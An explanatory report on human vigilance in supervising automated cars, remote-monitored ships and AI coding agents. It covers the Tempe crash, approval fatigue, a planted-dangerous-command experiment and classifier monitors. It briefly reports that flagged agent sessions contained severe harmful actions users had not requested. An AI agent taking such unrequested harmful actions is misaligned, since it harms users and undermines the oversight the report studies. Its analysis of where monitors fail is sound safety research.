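Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people watch the road from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Most of the cars waiting at junctions were at a safe distance, but a few stuck out into the lane, and drivers had to spot these because the automation could not. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the start. They also reacted more slowly and rated the task as demanding and stressful. The drop in detection is about as large as the steeper declines measured in the laboratory.

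In a follow-up experiment, 60 drivers did a similar task in which a parked car appeared every two or four seconds. About one car in 19 was dangerous. Detection fell between the first and second ten minutes and then stayed roughly level, much as Teichner's review of laboratory tasks would predict. Drivers missed more hazards when the cars came faster or when they could not tell which side the next one would be on. The researchers attributed the decline to overload. But false alarms fell along with hits, so drivers had probably also become less willing to report hazards. DeLucia concluded in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that people's known difficulty with monitoring over time extends to automated cars.

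Even the slower version of this task contained 48 hazards an hour, far more than drivers meet on real roads. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis of an automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or once every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour. It also lists 20 papers on vigilance in partly automated driving. Eighteen of them used simulators, and no drive in any of the 20 lasted longer than an hour.

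McWilliams and Ward report that drivers often rate their workload as lower after automated driving than after manual driving, whereas the drivers in Greenlee's study rated theirs as high. The tasks may explain the difference, because Greenlee's drivers had to judge a steady stream of parked cars, while a driver on an empty motorway has almost nothing to judge. A shore operator monitoring a ship on the open sea is more like the motorway driver, so a remedy that reduces the load on drivers like Greenlee's might not help her.

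### Smaller and mixed effects on real roads

Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, compared manual and partly automated driving on highways in Utah. Seventy-one people who had never used such automation drove four models of car in sessions of about 20 minutes. The researchers recorded their heart activity and had them press a button whenever a small motor on their arm vibrated. No measure differed significantly between manual and automated driving, and the statistical analysis strongly supported there being no difference. Time into the session made no significant difference either.

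The motor vibrated every three to five seconds and a research assistant sat beside these drivers, so their watch was not quiet. The test also measured how fast they responded to an obvious signal, and they could respond without looking at the road. The experiment is therefore good evidence that automation does not quickly make a new user drowsy, but weak evidence about whether that person would notice a rare hazard. In another on-road experiment with the same four models, which compared eight successive periods of driving, reactions slowed more over time when the automation was on.

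Drivers' attention may depend more on their experience with the car than on how long they have been driving that day. In the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, people seemed at first to pay more attention to the road with automation than without it. After six weeks of practice, they paid less attention when using it, at least on undemanding roads. An experiment that tested drivers or ship operators only on their first day would miss this change.

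Drivers also describe watching a less finished system more closely. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla owners said that Autopilot reduced their workload on highways, while the newer FSD Beta increased it because they had to be ready for a mistake at any moment. These owners were early adopters describing how supervising the car felt, and the interviews did not measure how many hazards they missed.

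### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it never predicted her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its designers had programmed it to delay braking for a second, partly to let the operator take control.

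The operator was looking down at her phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. Transport Topics quotes an investigator who counted 23 downward glances in the last three minutes. The final one lasted five seconds and ended about a second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

The investigators ruled out fatigue and called the distraction a typical effect of complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, so she had had many chances to learn that the car usually coped. But the show was running from the start of the trip, so her inattention that evening did not begin as a vigilance decrement. She was also breaking a company rule that other operators broke too. Uber seldom checked its cabin videos, yet it caught 18 operators using phones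 in the 11 months to February 2018.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one ready to take over and the other making notes about the car's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, because a new tablet had made the notes easier to enter and using one operator per car allowed the company to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. The second person could have spotted a hazard, and their presence reminded the driver to watch the road.

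Uber made four changes that bear directly on monitoring when it resumed tests in December 2018:

- It put a second person back in the car.
- It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two.
- It installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.
- It left Volvo's own emergency braking switched on.

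The time limit would not have prevented this crash, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes. A colleague would probably have noticed the phone, and the camera would have caught the long glances. Volvo's automatic braking might have saved the pedestrian without the operator's help, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so real performance could be worse.

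### Hazards around cars and drones

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared supervising an automated car with supervising a drone. Eighteen people at Cranfield University monitored one vehicle at a time through camera feeds, a vest that vibrated to show where hazards were, or both. In each trial the vehicle moved for about ten seconds before up to three others converged on it.

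People rated their situation awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, where hazards could also come from above and below. The vest improved their ratings without adding to their workload. A shore operator might likewise notice a vibrating alert while looking at another ship. However, the vest worked because the simulation already had each hazard's location, so it can help with a handover but not with a boat that the ship has failed to detect. Participants also expected a hazard within seconds in each of 18 trials, so the experiment could not show what happens after a long quiet spell.

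### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running commands and changing files. Most of the available figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and reported that the average user spent 20 hours a week with the tool.

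Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that resulted, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

That figure alone does not show inattention. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, and one who accepted them all without reading would approve 100%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may read plans more carefully, or they may disagree with them more often because a plan involves preferences as well as safety.

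Experienced users give an AI agent more freedom but also interrupt it more. jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises AI research, reports on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 or more. The share of turns, or single stretches of work by the agent, that users interrupted rose with experience from 5% to about 9%. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

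Experienced users plausibly stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent generally, stepping in when something looks wrong. But neither figure measures the share of the agent's errors that users catch. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more corrections, and people who distrust the agent may give up before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, adds that the product required approval for every action by default, so some users may just have been changing the setting to suit their preferences.

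### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's August 2026 article also reports an experiment that measured misses directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine request. Approving the command had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

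Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but it could have other causes. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session, and the testers who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 requests. By then, testers had also learned that every earlier request was safe. The article does not give the testers' false-alarm rate, so we cannot tell whether they became more reluctant to refuse, stopped reading, or did both.

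The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. People guarding their own files might do better. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. In this mode, a second program, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. Anthropic used the result to support making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The table shows the full comparison, reconstructed from the company's figures.

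| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so having a person review everything alongside it would have reduced the misses only to 110. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too. Two monitors on a ship that share a radar are similarly prone to missing the same things.

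Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Someone who reviews an AI agent's requests has to respond to every one, and may come to do so out of habit. The Sustained Attention to Response Task therefore suits this job much better than it suits a quiet ship watch. Someone who lets an agent run and watches for trouble has a task more like the shore operator's.

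### Five differences that matter

The table compares a shore operator on an ocean watch, a driver on a motorway and a person supervising a coding agent. Entries without a figure are judgements based on the cases above.

| | Ship | Car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rare are errors? | Serious ones may be months apart for one operator | The driver may have to step in every few hours | Small errors are common; the rate of dangerous ones is unknown |
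| Are they visible? | Sometimes only as a faint echo behind green flags | Usually through the windscreen, if the driver looks | Often in the text, if the reviewer reads and understands it |
| How fast must the person act? | Usually within minutes | Within seconds | Before approving; once a command runs, perhaps at once |
| Can the work pause? | Only if the ship has a safe state for that place and weather | Only after the driver finds somewhere to stop | Usually, because the agent can wait for an answer |
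| Do outcomes reveal misses? | A collision does, but many misses have no consequence | A crash does, but a near miss may go unnoticed | Deleted files may show quickly; a flaw in code may stay hidden for months |

Hidden errors are a particular problem for people who supervise AI agents. A driver who looks away may get a fright and watch more closely afterwards, but a reviewer who approves flawed code may see it run correctly and conclude that her quick check was good enough.

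### Which remedies transfer

For both cars and AI agents, the best-supported safeguard is an automatic check that does not depend on the supervisor's attention, although the main evidence comes from companies testing their own products. The principle also applies to ships if the check has its own sensors. For AI agents, the checking program should also look for signs of danger that a human reviewer would miss, so that the reviewer is not left with only the hardest cases.

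AI agents are easier to supervise on call than ships or cars. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and it can then wait all night for an answer. A ship can wait that long only in a safe state, and a sleeping driver cannot take over a moving car in a few seconds.

Designers of autonomous ships can learn from AI agents to request fewer approvals. If each of six ships required the operator to confirm a routine adjustment every half hour, she would receive 12 requests an hour and pass 50 in a little over four hours. By then she might be approving them without reading. Letting the ships make routine adjustments alone, and asking her only about decisions that could go badly wrong, would be safer. Anthropic similarly advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode. Its experiment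 tested one dangerous request among many routine ones, so it does not show how well people would do this.

A second person helps most when they can see that the first is not paying attention. They can do this in a test car or a control room, but someone who approves an agent's actions usually works alone at a screen. A colleague could still review the most consequential changes separately, preferably without seeing the first person's verdict, which would make it easy to agree.

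Gaze cameras suit cars better than ships. The Tempe operator was looking away from a pedestrian she could have seen, whereas an operator ashore may look straight at a faint radar echo without noticing it. For an AI agent, the software could record how long each request stayed on the screen before the user approved it. A user who approved a long command in half a second almost certainly didn't read it, though a slow approval wouldn't prove that they had.

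Planted signals are easiest to adapt for people who supervise AI agents. As the experiment showed, a program can display a dangerous command without acting on the user's answer, so the test puts nothing at risk. On a public road, a false hazard could make a driver brake or swerve into real traffic, so such tests belong in a simulator. Giving drivers points for good performance may be safer. Chong and Baldwin describe such a system that delayed fatigue and reduced lane departures, but the drivers were steering for themselves.

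Breaks are easiest to arrange for AI supervisors, who can stop work without finding a replacement, but the limit on work between breaks has to be measured differently for each job. A centre can count an operator's minutes at the desk. For someone who approves an AI agent's commands, the number of requests since the last break is probably a better measure, because 50 requests may arrive in an hour or over a whole day.
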